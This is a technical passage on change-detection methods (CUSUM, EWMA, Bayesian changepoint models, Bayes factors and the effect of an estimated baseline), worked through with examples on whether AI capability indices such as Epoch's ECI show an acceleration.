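Bourazas (2026), in the lecture notes *Statistical Process Control*, gives an example with 20 observations, the last ten from a process that has shifted up by 0.45 standard deviations. With k = 0.25 and h = 5.597, false alarms come 200 observations apart on average. S is 1.57 after the tenth observation. The next three values of z are 2.09, 0.99 and 2.90, which take S to 3.40, 4.14 and 6.79, so the alarm comes at the third observation after the shift. None of the 20 observations is three standard deviations from the baseline, so the usual single-point rule would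 have missed the shift.

The alarm came quickly by luck, because the same chart takes about 22 observations on average to catch a shift of this size. A CUSUM also dates a change only roughly. The usual estimate of when the shift began is the observation after the last reset to zero. Here the last zero was at the seventh observation, so the estimate is the eighth, which is three observations too early.

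If the real shift is smaller than k, S keeps falling back to zero and an alarm can take a very long time. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* gives an extreme example of setting the alternative too high. A coin that lands heads 55% of the time is tested for fairness against an alternative of 80%, and the evidence steadily shifts towards the false hypothesis that the coin is fair, because 55% is much closer to 50% than to 80%. Analysts should therefore set k for the smallest change that would matter to them.

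### Run lengths and delays

The usual choice is k = 0.5, for a one-sigma shift. A two-sided chart runs one CUSUM for increases and another for decreases. With h = 5 it has an average run length (ARL) of about 465 observations and catches a one-sigma shift after about 10. With h = 4 the figures are about 168 and 8. Knoth (2024), in *Statistical Process Control*, the manual of a software package for these charts, lists the published values for h = 4 as 168 and 8.38. They can also be checked with an approximation by David Siegmund:

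ARL ≈ (e^(2kb) − 2kb − 1) / (2k²), where b = h + 1.166

This formula gives the run length of a one-sided chart, which is 938 for k = 0.5 and h = 5. A two-sided chart has half that, 469. Replacing k with k − δ gives the delay, which is 10.3 observations for a one-sigma shift. With h = 4 and the same k, the two-sided run length is 169 and the delay is 8.3 observations.

An analyst who only wants to know whether AI progress has sped up needs only the upward chart. At h = 5, its ARL is about 930 releases. At four releases a year, that averages more than 230 years between false alarms, which is longer than necessary. Bourazas lists h = 2.849 for an ARL of 100 releases, or 25 years.

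A long ARL does not rule out an early false alarm, because it is an average of waiting times that vary widely. For k = 0.5 and h = 3 the ARL is about 117 observations, but according to the figures in Knoth's manual, half of all false alarms come within 82 observations and 5% within nine.

The delays above apply when S is zero at the time of the break. If the chart has been running for some time, S is often a little above zero, so the alarm comes sooner. For the two-sided chart with h = 4, the average delay drops from 8.4 observations to 7.7.

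### In what sense the CUSUM is optimal

In 1971, Gary Lorden proposed judging a monitoring rule by its worst-case delay, which is the average delay for the least favourable break date and the least favourable data before it. The best rule is the one with the shortest worst-case delay among all rules with at least a given ARL. Lorden showed that the ratio of the CUSUM's worst-case delay to the shortest possible approaches 1 as the required ARL grows. In 1986, George Moustakides proved that the CUSUM is exactly the best rule for every ARL.

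Other rules can be faster than the CUSUM if the break does not come at the worst moment. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, simulated a half-sigma shift with every rule set to an ARL of 1,000. The CUSUM had the shortest worst-case delay, but the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure was quicker when the change came later. Shiryaev–Roberts adds up the evidence over all possible break dates, while the CUSUM takes the maximum.

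Their review also gives the shortest possible detection delay for a long ARL, which is roughly ln(ARL) divided by the average evidence per observation after the change. For a shift of δ standard deviations, that average is δ²/2. Making false alarms ten times rarer therefore adds about 4.6 observations to the delay for a one-sigma shift, and about 18, four times as many, for a half-sigma shift.

If the damage from an undetected change compounds, each extra observation of delay does more harm than the last, so average delay is the wrong thing to minimise. Halme and Koivunen describe a result by Vincent Poor showing that the best rule in this case is still a CUSUM, but one that adds a small positive constant at every step, so it raises the alarm sooner.

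All these proofs assume that the analyst knows the distribution of the data both before and after the change, and Moustakides's also assumes independent observations. AI series satisfy neither condition. Dependence is the more obvious problem. In an example from Bourazas, a chart has a nominal ARL of 200, but each observation carries over half of the previous deviation, so false alarms come every 38 observations on average. If deviations tend to alternate in sign instead, the ARL rises to 743. The standard remedy is to fit a model of the dependence and run the CUSUM on that model's prediction errors, but an index with 17 frontier points gives little data to fit one, so simulation is more practical, as with retrospective tests.

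### Shewhart and EWMA charts

Walter Shewhart's chart, from the 1920s, applies the single-point rule from the invented series, usually with limits three standard deviations above and below the baseline. It is a CUSUM with k = 3 and h = 0, so it is optimal for shifts of six standard deviations. Because it uses only the latest point, it takes about 44 observations to detect a shift of one standard deviation.

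An EWMA chart (exponentially weighted moving average) falls between the two. Its statistic is

E = λ × z + (1 − λ) × E

where the E on the right is the previous value and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. Old observations fade gradually, whereas the CUSUM drops them all at a reset. A small λ means a long memory. Knoth lists results for two EWMA charts that each raise a false alarm every 500 observations. With λ = 0.03 the chart catches a half-sigma shift after 29 observations, against 89 with λ = 0.5. For a three-sigma shift the short memory is better, with a delay of 1.9 observations against 4.0. Since no single setting suits every size of change, many practitioners run a Shewhart chart and a CUSUM side by side.

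### When the slope changes

Most of this theory is about level shifts, but the claim about AI is that the slope has changed. Each release after the break should therefore lie further above the old baseline than the one before.

In this example, the slope is 8.3 points a year before the break and 15.5 after, close to the 8 and 15 that Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports for the ECI. One frontier model appears each quarter, the break comes just after a release, and the analyst knows the baseline exactly (detection delays are longer when the baseline is estimated). The noise has an illustrative standard deviation of 1.5 points. Epoch AI's 90% intervals for four frontier models from September 2024 to April 2025 imply standard deviations of about 0.9 to 1.5.

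The slope rises by 7.2 points a year, so the series moves away from the old baseline by 1.8 points per release, or 1.2 standard deviations. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, the expected path is:

| Release after the break | Months after the break | Expected distance above the baseline (points) | The same in standard deviations (z) | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Second | 6 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
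| Third | 9 | 5.4 | 3.6 | 5.7 |

S passes 5 at the third release, nine months after the break, though noise can make the alarm come earlier or later. The alarm comes by the third release in about 70% of cases and almost always by the fourth, and the average delay is about 3.3 releases. Lowering h to 2.849 would shorten the average delay to about 2.6 releases, but false alarms would come every 25 years instead of every 230.

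The CUSUM is not the fastest chart for a change this large. For a break of nearly the same size in the invented series, the single-point rule with a threshold of three standard deviations took about 2.9 releases, with a somewhat shorter ARL of about 740. Published results in Knoth's manual show the same pattern. They give average delays for two-sided charts with an ARL of 465 when the process moves away from its baseline at a constant rate:

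| Movement per observation (standard deviations) | Shewhart chart | EWMA chart, λ = 0.133 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 96 | 54 |
| 0.10 | 19 | 13 |
| 0.56 | 5.2 | 4.9 |
| 1.00 | 3.4 | 3.6 |

Adding up evidence helps mainly when the distance from the baseline grows slowly. A larger k also makes the CUSUM detect a big slope change faster. The most direct solution is to return to the likelihood ratio and give later releases more weight, because the alternative hypothesis predicts that they are further from the baseline. The analyst must then calculate a separate sum for each possible break date and use the largest, which is easy with a few dozen releases.

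The nine-month detection delay depends heavily on the assumptions. If the slope rises by only a third, from 8.3 to 11 points a year, the expected path passes 5 at the sixth release, after 18 months. A gradual acceleration also takes longer to detect. If the slope took a year to climb from 8.3 to 15.5, S would pass 5 at the fifth release, 15 months after the climb began.

The kind of noise matters even more. The example treats the noise as measurement error, which affects only one model's score. But part of the scatter may come from permanent shocks, for example if a lab finds a better training method earlier than expected and later models keep the improvement. A CUSUM of the distance from the baseline would then raise many false alarms, so the analyst should instead monitor the gain from each release to the next. The break raises the average gain by a constant 1.2 standard deviations (if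 the permanent shocks are also 1.5 points in size), which is an ordinary level shift. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, the average delay is then about eight releases, or two years. An analyst who wants to claim a delay of nine months needs evidence that most of the noise is measurement error.

### When releases speed up

The delay is a number of releases, but forecasters and policymakers care about months. The two no longer correspond when the pace of releases changes. In the worked example the series rises above its old baseline by 7.2 points a year however often developers release models. More frequent releases give more measurements, each a smaller step further from the baseline:

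| Time between frontier releases | Alarm on the expected path | Months after the break | Years between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Second release | 12 | About 465 |
| 3 months | Third release | 9 | About 230 |
| 6 weeks | Fifth release | 7.5 | About 115 |
| 1 month | Sixth release | 6 | About 80 |

Going from quarterly to monthly releases doubles the number of releases needed to detect a break but shortens the delay by only three months, because the gap takes time to open up. False alarms also come three times as often in calendar time, since the ARL is a fixed number of releases. An analyst who wants a fixed number of years between false alarms has to raise h as releases become more frequent.

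The gain is probably smaller than the table suggests, because the table treats every release as independent evidence. Epoch's list of frontier reasoning models has o1-mini on 12 September 2024, o1 on 17 December, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 31 March 2025 and o3 on 16 April, with gaps of 96, 104 and 16 days. If a quirk of the benchmarks favours all reasoning models, for example, the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 share that error, and the CUSUM counts it twice in 16 days.

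Setting the baseline as a gain per release instead of per year causes a worse problem. Suppose progress accelerates from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year while frontier releases increase from four to seven and a half a year. The gain per release stays at about 2.1 points, so a chart of these gains would miss the acceleration. If releases became more frequent but yearly progress stayed the same, the chart would show a false slowdown. Analysts can avoid both errors by calculating each model's distance from a baseline drawn against calendar time.

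A long gap between releases delays detection regardless of the threshold. Bogaart and colleagues note that GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year after its release in March 2023, and that no model since has led for as long. If the underlying trend had changed early in that year, a chart of frontier models would have had no new point showing the change until another model took the lead.

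## Bayesian changepoint models

A Bayesian changepoint model gives the probability that the trend has broken, and it spreads that probability over the possible break dates. A forecaster choosing between two growth rates needs this probability, but a CUSUM alarm shows only that the evidence for a change has passed a threshold. Before seeing the data, the analyst using a Bayesian model has to state how likely a break is.

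### Priors, likelihood and posterior

A Bayesian changepoint model starts with a prior for when breaks happen. The usual choice is a constant hazard H, the chance of a break between one release and the next. Breaks then come 1/H releases apart on average, and the time since the last break doesn't affect the chance of another.

The analyst also needs a prior for the growth rate before and after a break. A very vague prior counts against a break, even though it may look neutral. If the model treats a slope change of 100 points a year as no less plausible than one of 7, it spreads its predictions over outcomes that never happen and assigns little probability to the modest change that did.

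The likelihood describes how measurements scatter around the trend, typically as normal noise with a given standard deviation. Multiplying it by the priors and rescaling so that the total is 1 gives the posterior, the probability of each possibility after seeing the data. In a complete record with at most one break, the possibilities are "no break" and each candidate date. For each one, the analyst averages the likelihood over the growth rates the prior allows. The posterior includes a probability that there was no break, which a bootstrap of the break date does not give.

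### The run-length algorithm

Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, showed how to update these probabilities exactly after each new observation. Their method tracks the run length r, the number of observations since the last break. After each observation, r either grows by one or drops to zero. The algorithm keeps a probability for every possible r and repeats four steps:

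1. For each run length, calculate π, the probability density of the new observation given only the data in that run.
2. Calculate the growth probability, P(r) × π × (1 − H), which moves to run length r + 1.
3. Calculate the changepoint probability, the sum of P(r) × π × H over all run lengths, which moves to run length 0.
4. Divide everything by the total, and add the new observation to the data of each run that has grown.

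Suppose an index rises by 2, 3 and then 6 points in three releases. Each gain has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 point. The prior for the average gain in any run is normal, with mean 2 and standard deviation 2. Breaks come every ten releases on average, so H = 0.1. A run begins just before the first gain.

For a run that already contains n gains, the next gain has a normal distribution with

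mean = (0.5 + sum of the gains) / (0.25 + n), variance = 1 + 1 / (0.25 + n)

(The sample program in Gundersen (2019), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, an explanation of the algorithm with the same title, passes this variance to a function that expects a standard deviation, so anyone who copies it should take the square root.)

Only one run exists at the first update, so the first gain provides no evidence about breaks. Run length 1 gets a probability of 0.9 and run length 0 gets 0.1.

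The second gain, 3, has a density of 0.225 if it continues the first run and 0.161 if it starts a new one. The growth probabilities are 0.9 × 0.225 × 0.9 = 0.182 for run length 2 and 0.1 × 0.161 × 0.9 = 0.015 for run length 1. The changepoint probability is 0.1 × (0.9 × 0.225 + 0.1 × 0.161) = 0.022. Dividing each by their total, 0.219, gives probabilities of 83%, 7% and 10% for run lengths 2, 1 and 0.

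The third gain, 6, is a surprise for the old run, whose two gains predicted about 2.4. Its density is 0.0042 if that run continues, 0.0173 if a run began with the second gain, and 0.0360 if one begins now. Multiplying and rescaling as before gives the last row of this table:

| After the gain of | Run length 0 | Run length 1 | Run length 2 | Run length 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 10% | 90% | | |
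| 3 points | 10% | 7% | 83% | |
| 6 points | 10% | 39% | 13% | 38% |

After one surprising release, a break just before it is about as probable as no break. The forecast for the next gain, averaged over all four possibilities, is 4.1 points. If the fourth gain is also 6, the probability that a new run began with the third gain rises to 69%, and the probability of no break falls to 9%. If the fourth gain is 2, the probability of no break rises to 56%.

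The column for run length 0 stays at 10%. The algorithm scores each observation under the old run, so run length 0 means a break after the latest release, about which there is no data yet. With a constant hazard H, the probability of run length 0 always equals H, so it cannot signal a break. Evidence of a break appears in the short, nonzero run lengths.

The 2007 paper contains no rule for declaring a break. hamzafb, in *Notes on Bayesian Online Change Point Detection*, suggests raising an alarm when the probability of one chosen run length passes a threshold. Choosing a longer run length delays the alarm, and the rule tends to flag several neighbouring releases for one break. Adding up the probabilities of all short run lengths avoids choosing one.

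The result depends on the hazard. *Bayesian Online Change Point Detection for Baseline Shifts* (2022) explains that expecting breaks more often makes the algorithm more sensitive. With H = 0.02, the probability of a break just before the third gain would be 14% instead of 39%, and after a fourth gain of 6 it would be 50% instead of 69%. Adams and MacKay assumed an average of 250 observations between breaks for oil-well measurements and daily stock returns, and 1,000 weeks for coal-mining disasters. Gundersen counted three changes in 200 artificial points and set H to 1/60, although the true value was 1/80. Setting the hazard by looking at the series uses the same data twice, which is a more serious problem when the series has 17 points.

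An index with a steady trend needs a different model of each run. hamzafb proposes a Bayesian linear regression on time, so that each break starts a new line. But Adams and MacKay assume that the parameters of each run are independent, so the new line does not have to meet the old one, and its slope does not depend on the old slope. For AI progress, this assumption discards useful information, because a speed-up of a third is more plausible than an entirely unrelated growth rate.

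### Shiryaev's rule and the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic

Albert Shiryaev had worked out when to raise an alarm in the early 1960s. His version is simpler than a run-length model because it assumes that the analyst knows the distribution of the data before and after the break. Let O be the current odds that a break has already happened, H the hazard, and L the likelihood ratio of the newest observation. Then

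new O = L × (O + H) / (1 − H)

and the probability of a break is O / (1 + O). Shiryaev assigned a cost of 1 to a false alarm and a cost w to each observation of delay. He proved that the rule with the lowest expected cost is to raise an alarm as soon as the probability of a break reaches a fixed threshold.

Finding the exact threshold takes numerical work, but a rough calculation shows how it depends on the harm done by false alarms and by delay. When breaks are rare, reducing the probability of a false alarm to α delays detection by about ln(1/α) / I observations, where I is the average evidence per observation after the break (0.5 for a one-sigma shift). If w is the harm of one release of delay relative to that of a false alarm, the total harm, α + w × ln(1/α) / I, is lowest when α = w / I. The threshold should therefore be about 98% if a false alarm does as much harm as 100 releases of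 delay (w = 0.01), and roughly 80% if it does as much harm as ten.

Halme and Koivunen also show that if a rule raises an alarm only when the probability of a break is at least 95%, the alarm has at most a 5% chance of being false. This holds only if the hazard and the distributions before and after the break are specified correctly.

The hazard has a large effect on the probabilities. In the CUSUM example for a slope change, the first three releases after the break lay 1.2, 2.4 and 3.6 standard deviations above the baseline. With the same one-sigma alternative, and with O starting from zero, Shiryaev's formula gives:

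| Average spacing of breaks | First release | Second release | Third release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 releases | 18% | 71% | 98% |
| 50 releases | 4% | 29% | 91% |
| 200 releases | 1% | 9% | 70% |

An analyst with no idea how often breaks happen can divide O by H and let H shrink towards zero. The result is the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic:

new R = L × (R + 1)

*Asymptotic Bayesian Theory of Quickest Change Detection for Hidden Markov Models* (2016) notes that R gives every possible break date the same weight. R is no longer a probability, but raising an alarm when it exceeds A guarantees an average run length of at least A. In the example, R goes from 2 to 20 to 469.

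According to *Quickest Change-Point Detection* (2013), Shiryaev and S. W. Roberts developed the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure independently, and Moshe Pollak named it in 1985. Of all rules with a given ARL, it has the smallest total delay across all possible break dates, according to *On Optimality Properties of the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (2007).

In their simulation with an ARL of 1,000, Halme and Koivunen also tested Shiryaev's rule with hazards of 1/50 and 1/1,000, and both versions performed much like Shiryaev–Roberts. The choice of hazard therefore matters a great deal when an analyst reports a probability, but much less when the analyst only wants an alarm and resets the threshold to keep the ARL the same.

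### How prior odds change the answer

For a finished record, the evidence comes in a single number, the Bayes factor. It is the average likelihood of the data under the model with a break, taken over all its dates and slopes, divided by the average likelihood under the model without one. Then

odds of a break after the data = Bayes factor × odds before the data

The April 2024 break in the ECI reported by Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* has a Bayes factor of 5.7. If someone initially thought a break was a quarter as likely as no break, multiplying their prior odds of 0.25 by 5.7 gives odds of 1.4 to 1 in favour of a break, or a probability of 59%. Reaching 95% from the same prior odds would take a Bayes factor of 76.

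It is hard to judge whether 4 to 1 against is reasonable, but a hazard makes it easier. Seventeen frontier points have 16 gaps in which a break could fall, so the prior odds of exactly one break against none are 16 × H / (1 − H). The ECI had about four frontier releases a year, which allows a translation into years:

| Average spacing of breaks | In years | Prior odds against a break | Probability of a break, Bayes factor 5.7 |
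|---|---|---|---|
| 20 releases | 5 | 1.2 to 1 | 83% |
| 50 releases | 12 | 3.1 to 1 | 65% |
| 65 releases | 16 | 4 to 1 | 59% |
| 100 releases | 25 | 6.2 to 1 | 48% |
| 200 releases | 50 | 12.4 to 1 | 31% |

Odds of 4 to 1 against a break imply that the growth of AI capabilities changes about once in 16 years. Someone who expects a new training method to change it every five years should be fairly confident that a break happened, while the same evidence leaves a more sceptical reader undecided.

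### Getting a Bayes factor from BIC

Analysts seldom calculate the averages. Most compare the BIC of the two fitted models and use

Bayes factor ≈ exp((BIC without a break − BIC with a break) / 2)

A factor of 5.7 corresponds to a BIC difference of about 3.5. The formula approximates the logarithm of the average likelihood by ln L − (p/2) × ln n, which is minus half the BIC. *Estimation, inference and model selection for jump regression models* (2026) shows which terms this omits. These terms, which include the prior for the parameters, do not grow with n, so they are much smaller than the other terms in a long series.

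With 17 points, ln n is only 2.8, so the terms BIC omits can matter as much as the ones it keeps. A hinge model with unknown noise has five parameters, which leaves about three points for each. *Bayesian Analysis of Multiway Tables in Association Studies* (2012) warns, for a different kind of model, that BIC approximates Bayes factors poorly unless the sample is much larger than the number of parameters.

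Some analysts like BIC because it doesn't require them to choose a prior. *Approximate Bayes factors for unit root testing* (2021), which applies BIC to financial series, considers this more objective. But *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019) points out that BIC corresponds to an implicit prior with as much information as a single observation. For a series like the ECI, with evenly spaced releases and noise of 1.5 points, this prior gives the slope change a standard deviation of about 6 points a year. That is not absurd for a trend that used to rise by 8 points a year, but few people who quote a BIC know they have assumed it. With a prior twice as wide, the Bayes factor would fall from 5.7 to about 2.9, and the probability of a break from 59% to 42%.

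BIC also tends to favour the more complex model in small samples. *Extracting Bayesian Evidence from Frequentist p-Values* (2026) discusses a correction by Bickel that raises the likelihood ratio to the power (n − 1)/n, and shows that this is equivalent to centring the implicit prior on "no change" instead of on the best estimate. The derivation is for one extra parameter. If it also holds for a hinge, which adds two, a Bayes factor of 5.7 from 17 points falls to 4.4, and the probability of a break falls to 52%. The correction uses the effective number of observations, which is smaller than 17 when frontier points depend on one another.

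The break date causes the largest error because the approximation is not justified for changepoints, as *Exact posterior distributions over the segmentation space and model selection* (2010) notes. The number of parameters to count for the date is therefore a matter of convention. With 17 points, each extra parameter divides the Bayes factor by √17, or about 4.1. A Bayes factor of 5.7 that counts the date as one parameter would become 23.5 if the date were not counted and 0.34 if it counted as three. Someone who started at 4 to 1 against a break would then put its probability at 85% or 8%, respectively.

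The guide to *fastcpd* derives a modified BIC for changepoints from a uniform prior on their locations. For a short series, an exact calculation is better. An analyst can calculate the average likelihood for each of about 15 candidate dates, then average over the dates. If the slopes have a normal prior and the noise is known, each term has a formula, so a spreadsheet is enough.

### Do the results depend too much on the analyst?

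Critics object that two people can analyse the same data and report different probabilities, such as the 83% and 31% in the table above. The result also depends on the choice of models, since a Bayesian analysis only compares the curves the analyst includes. In Moss's *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, for instance, four curve shapes fit the time horizons equally well but give different forecasts.

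Suppose the straight line keeps its prior probability of 80%, while a hinge and a smooth acceleration get 10% each, and each is favoured over the line by a Bayes factor of 5.7. The probability of some speed-up is still 59%, but the probability of a hinge, and hence of a definite break date, is now 29%. Analysts can also bias the result unintentionally by giving every candidate model the same prior probability, which *Estimation, inference and model selection for jump regression models* describes as common practice. Epoch AI compared eight curves, and only the global straight line rules out a change of pace. Epoch judged the curves by their prediction errors and gave them no probabilities, but an analyst who weighted all eight equally would start with odds of 7 to 1 in favour of a change.

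Bayesians reply that frequentist tests involve the same choices without making them explicit. A hinge test compares one alternative with one null hypothesis, and the analyst must still choose the scale, the starting date and how much of each end to skip. Moss points out that METR's trend allows only one shape. In a CUSUM, k is a guess about the size of the change. The alarm threshold also implies a view about how common breaks are. Stopping when the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic reaches 100 means acting at odds of about 100 × H, where H is the prior probability of a break at each release. Those odds are 5 to 1 if breaks come every 20 releases, but only 1 to 2 if they come every 200.

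This reply is right about the choices, but a frequentist error rate still has an advantage. An ARL of 100 releases depends only on the baseline and the noise, not on how often breaks happen, whereas Shiryaev's 5% limit on false alarms fails if the hazard is wrong. An analyst can report the alarm rule's ARL alongside a table of break probabilities for a range of hazards and slope priors. If the probability of a break stays above 80% throughout the range, the choice of prior matters little. With a Bayes factor of 5.7, the probability falls to 80% or below in part of the range.

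## When the baseline trend is itself an estimate

Published ARLs, such as 930 releases for k = 0.5 and h = 5, are right only if the analyst knows the baseline and noise exactly. With an AI series, the analyst has to estimate the level, slope and noise from a handful of early points, and any error stays in the chart as long as they use that baseline.

### How estimation changes run lengths

In practice the analyst calculates z, the distance that the CUSUM adds up, as (x − μ̂)/σ̂, where x is the new observation and μ̂ and σ̂ are the mean and standard deviation estimated from the baseline. Lombard and Hawkins (2019), in *CUSUM Average Run Length*, point out that z then no longer has a standard normal distribution, and that successive values of z are no longer independent because they all contain the same errors in μ̂ and σ̂. Because a CUSUM adds up small, persistent deviations, it also accumulates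 those caused by errors in the baseline.

Jensen, Jones-Farmer and colleagues (2006) reviewed the literature in *Effects of Parameter Estimation on Control Chart Properties* and found that most studies of control charts had long ignored the effects of estimating the baseline. Jones, Champ and Rigdon (2001) had shown in *Performance Analysis of Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts When Parameters Are Estimated* that estimation can make an EWMA chart raise many more false alarms and detect real changes more slowly. For the CUSUM, *The Run Length Distribution of the CUSUM Chart with Estimated Parameters* (Jones-Farmer, Champ and Rigdon, 2004) gave a way to approximate the whole distribution of run lengths.

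Huberts, Schoonhoven and Does (2019) measured the size of this effect in *The effect of continuously updating control chart limits on control chart performance*. They simulated 100,000 two-sided CUSUM charts, each with its own baseline made up of samples of five measurements. They set the threshold that would give an ARL of 370 if the analyst knew the true values.

| Baseline samples | ARL, averaged over all charts | A tenth of charts had an ARL below | A tenth had an ARL above |
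|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 205 | 5 | 264 |
| 200 | 257 | 106 | 401 |
| 2,000 | 347 | 299 | 389 |

When the baseline is estimated from five samples, one chart in ten raises a false alarm at least once every five observations or so. Users can't tell whether their chart is one of these without knowing the true baseline.

Gandy and Kvaløy (2011), in *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods*, found the same spread in average run length (ARL) with 50 single observations as the baseline and a target ARL of 100. Only about half of the charts reached the target, and more than 20% had an ARL below 50. The spread was still substantial with 1,000 past observations.

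Errors in the noise estimate matter as much as errors in the average. Eight points around a fitted line leave six degrees of freedom for estimating the noise. With normal errors, the estimate is at least 30% too low in 18% of cases and at least 30% too high in 12%. By Siegmund's approximation, an estimate 30% too low cuts the upward chart's ARL from about 930 releases to about 90, even if the baseline is perfect. An estimate 30% too high raises it to about 25,000. *Nonparametric Cusum Charts for Angular Data* (2017) cites a realistic example from a 1998 textbook by Douglas Hawkins and David Olwell, in which estimating the variance makes the true ARL differ from the nominal one by a factor of about 100.

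The average run length (ARL) over all possible baselines is a poor guide because a few very long runs dominate it. *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026) notes that estimated limits can make early false alarms more likely even where the ARL rises. *Controlling the EWMA $S^2$ control chart false alarm behavior* (2021) reports this pattern for a chart that monitors variance. On that chart, smaller baselines make early false alarms more likely, and with fewer than 50 baseline samples some runs are extremely long. Correcting the threshold to bring the ARL to its target can make short runs more common, as it did when Gandy and Kvaløy tried it.

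Collecting more baseline data would reduce the estimation error, but the amounts needed are large. *On the Design of Control Charts with Guaranteed Conditional Performance* (Does, Goedhart and Woodall, 2020) gives the standard advice as 20 to 40 samples of about five measurements. A Shewhart chart needs about 300 single measurements to behave on average as if the user knew the true values, and charts of variance need several thousand before different users get similar results. *CUSUM Charts with Controlled Conditional Performance Under Estimated Parameters* (Saleh, Zwetsloot and colleagues, 2016) calls the amounts that a CUSUM needs "impractically large". *An Adaptive Upper One-Sided Cumulative Sum Control Chart with Joint Parameter Optimization* (2026) recommends at least 100 baseline samples even for a production run of only 30 inspections. By comparison, the ECI had six frontier points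 before April 2024.

### A trend fitted to eight releases

These results are all for a flat baseline. A trend is worse because an error in the estimated slope causes a forecast error that grows with time. Suppose an analyst fits a line to eight equally spaced releases whose noise has standard deviation σ. The standard error of the slope is σ divided by the square root of the sum of squared distances from the midpoint of the series. That sum is 42, so the standard error is 0.154σ per release.

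Now suppose the fitted slope happens to be one standard error too low and nothing else is wrong. The true trend crosses the fitted line in the middle of the baseline and has already drifted 0.69σ above it by the first new release. A CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5 then takes this path on average:

| New release | True trend above the fitted line (σ) | S | Standard deviation of the prediction error (σ) |
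|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.69 | 0.19 | 1.27 |
| Second | 0.85 | 0.54 | 1.36 |
| Fourth | 1.16 | 1.70 | 1.57 |
| Sixth | 1.47 | 3.48 | 1.81 |
| Seventh | 1.62 | 4.60 | 1.94 |
| Eighth | 1.77 | 5.88 | 2.07 |

The chart raises a false alarm at about the eighth new release, or after two years at four releases a year. The fitted slope will be at least this much too low about 16% of the time. Allowing for slope errors of every size and for errors in the level, the chance of a false alarm within eight releases is at least 20%. It would be under 1% if the analyst knew the true line.

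The last column comes from the standard formula for the variance of a prediction error:

σ² × (1 + 1/m + (t − t̄)²/Sₜ)

Here m is the number of baseline releases, t̄ is their average date, and Sₜ is the sum of their squared distances from t̄. Sₜ is 42 in the example and is unrelated to the CUSUM's S. The 1 accounts for the new model's own noise, 1/m for uncertainty in the level, and the last term for uncertainty in the slope, which grows with the square of the new model's distance in time from the middle of the baseline.

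Dividing each new distance by this larger standard deviation is correct for a single release but does not fix the CUSUM. The prediction errors of successive releases all contain the same slope error, so they are strongly correlated (0.75 between the seventh and eighth), and the CUSUM adds up that same error repeatedly.

If the fitted slope is too high, the chart detects a speed-up late instead. In the earlier example, the slope rose by a third, and the expected path crossed the threshold at the sixth release. If the fitted slope is one standard error too high, the same speed-up isn't detected until the ninth release, nine months later.

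Doubling the number of baseline releases cuts the slope's standard error by a factor of 2.8. With 16 baseline releases, a slope estimated one standard error too low causes a false alarm at about the 15th new release, and with 32, at about the 33rd. As a rough rule, an error of this size causes a false alarm after about as many new releases as the baseline contains.

A larger k helps much less. Zwetsloot and Woodall (2017), in *A Head-to-Head Comparative Study of Control Charts based on Estimated Parameters*, found that an error in the estimated average shortens the run length of a CUSUM but hardly affects a Shewhart chart, which depends mainly on the noise estimate. Does and colleagues add that charts designed for small shifts are affected most, which is a reason to choose a larger k when the baseline is flat. With a trend, the gap eventually outgrows any k. In the example, setting k to 1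 and lowering h to 2.6 to keep the same nominal ARL only delays the alarm from the eighth release to the ninth.

Real release dates are unevenly spaced. Half of the six early frontier points on the ECI are from around the end of 2021, so the slope of a line through all six depends heavily on the last point, from February 2024. If that score alone were five points too low, the fitted slope would be too low by roughly two points a year, about a quarter of the growth rate Epoch reports for the period.

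### Correlated errors and uneven error bars

The eight-release example assumes independent errors of equal size, but in AI series the frontier filter and the shared test tasks both make neighbouring errors correlated. An error common to all models does not change the slope, but two models of similar ability often succeed or fail on the same few borderline tasks, so their errors are more alike than those of models far apart in ability.

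Correlation of this kind raises the slope's true standard error but lowers the one the analyst reports. If half of each deviation carries over to the next release, the true standard error rises from 0.154σ to 0.20σ. The fitted line also follows the slow swings, so the points lie closer to it, the noise estimate comes out about 20% too low, and the analyst reports a standard error of about 0.12σ. If the estimated slope is one true standard error too low, the false alarm then comes at about the fifth new release.

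Eight points are far too few to estimate how much carries over from one point to the next, so the analyst has to assume a value or try several. According to Does and colleagues, few researchers have combined correlated data with limits that allow for estimation error, and they name only one example.

Error bars that change along the series cause a different problem in each of the two main AI measures. On the ECI, older scores are less certain. If the first four of the eight releases have three times the noise of the last four, an ordinary fit gives a slope with a standard error of 0.35σ, where σ is the noise of the recent releases. Weighting each point by the inverse of its variance reduces this to 0.29σ, which is still nearly twice the standard error when all eight releases have noise σ.

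For METR's time horizons, the new estimates are the uncertain ones. If the noise doubles after the baseline period and the analyst keeps using the old noise value, the average run length (ARL) before a false alarm falls from about 930 releases to about 27, even if the analyst knows the trend exactly. Dividing each model's distance from the trend by that model's own standard error corrects this.

### Wider limits

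One remedy is to raise the threshold until most baselines give an acceptable ARL. Gandy and Kvaløy choose the threshold with a bootstrap:

1. Fit the baseline and the noise to the past data.
2. Generate many artificial baselines from that fit, and estimate the chart's parameters again from each one.
3. For each artificial baseline, find the threshold that would give the desired ARL if the original fit were the truth, and compare it with the threshold its own estimates suggest.
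4. Raise the real chart's threshold by enough to cover the shortfall in, say, 90% of cases.

In simulations with a target average run length of 100, the adjusted charts reached the target in about 90% of cases, as intended, and detected a one-sigma shift only slightly later than unadjusted charts. Saleh and colleagues also found that the adjustment slowed detection relatively little.

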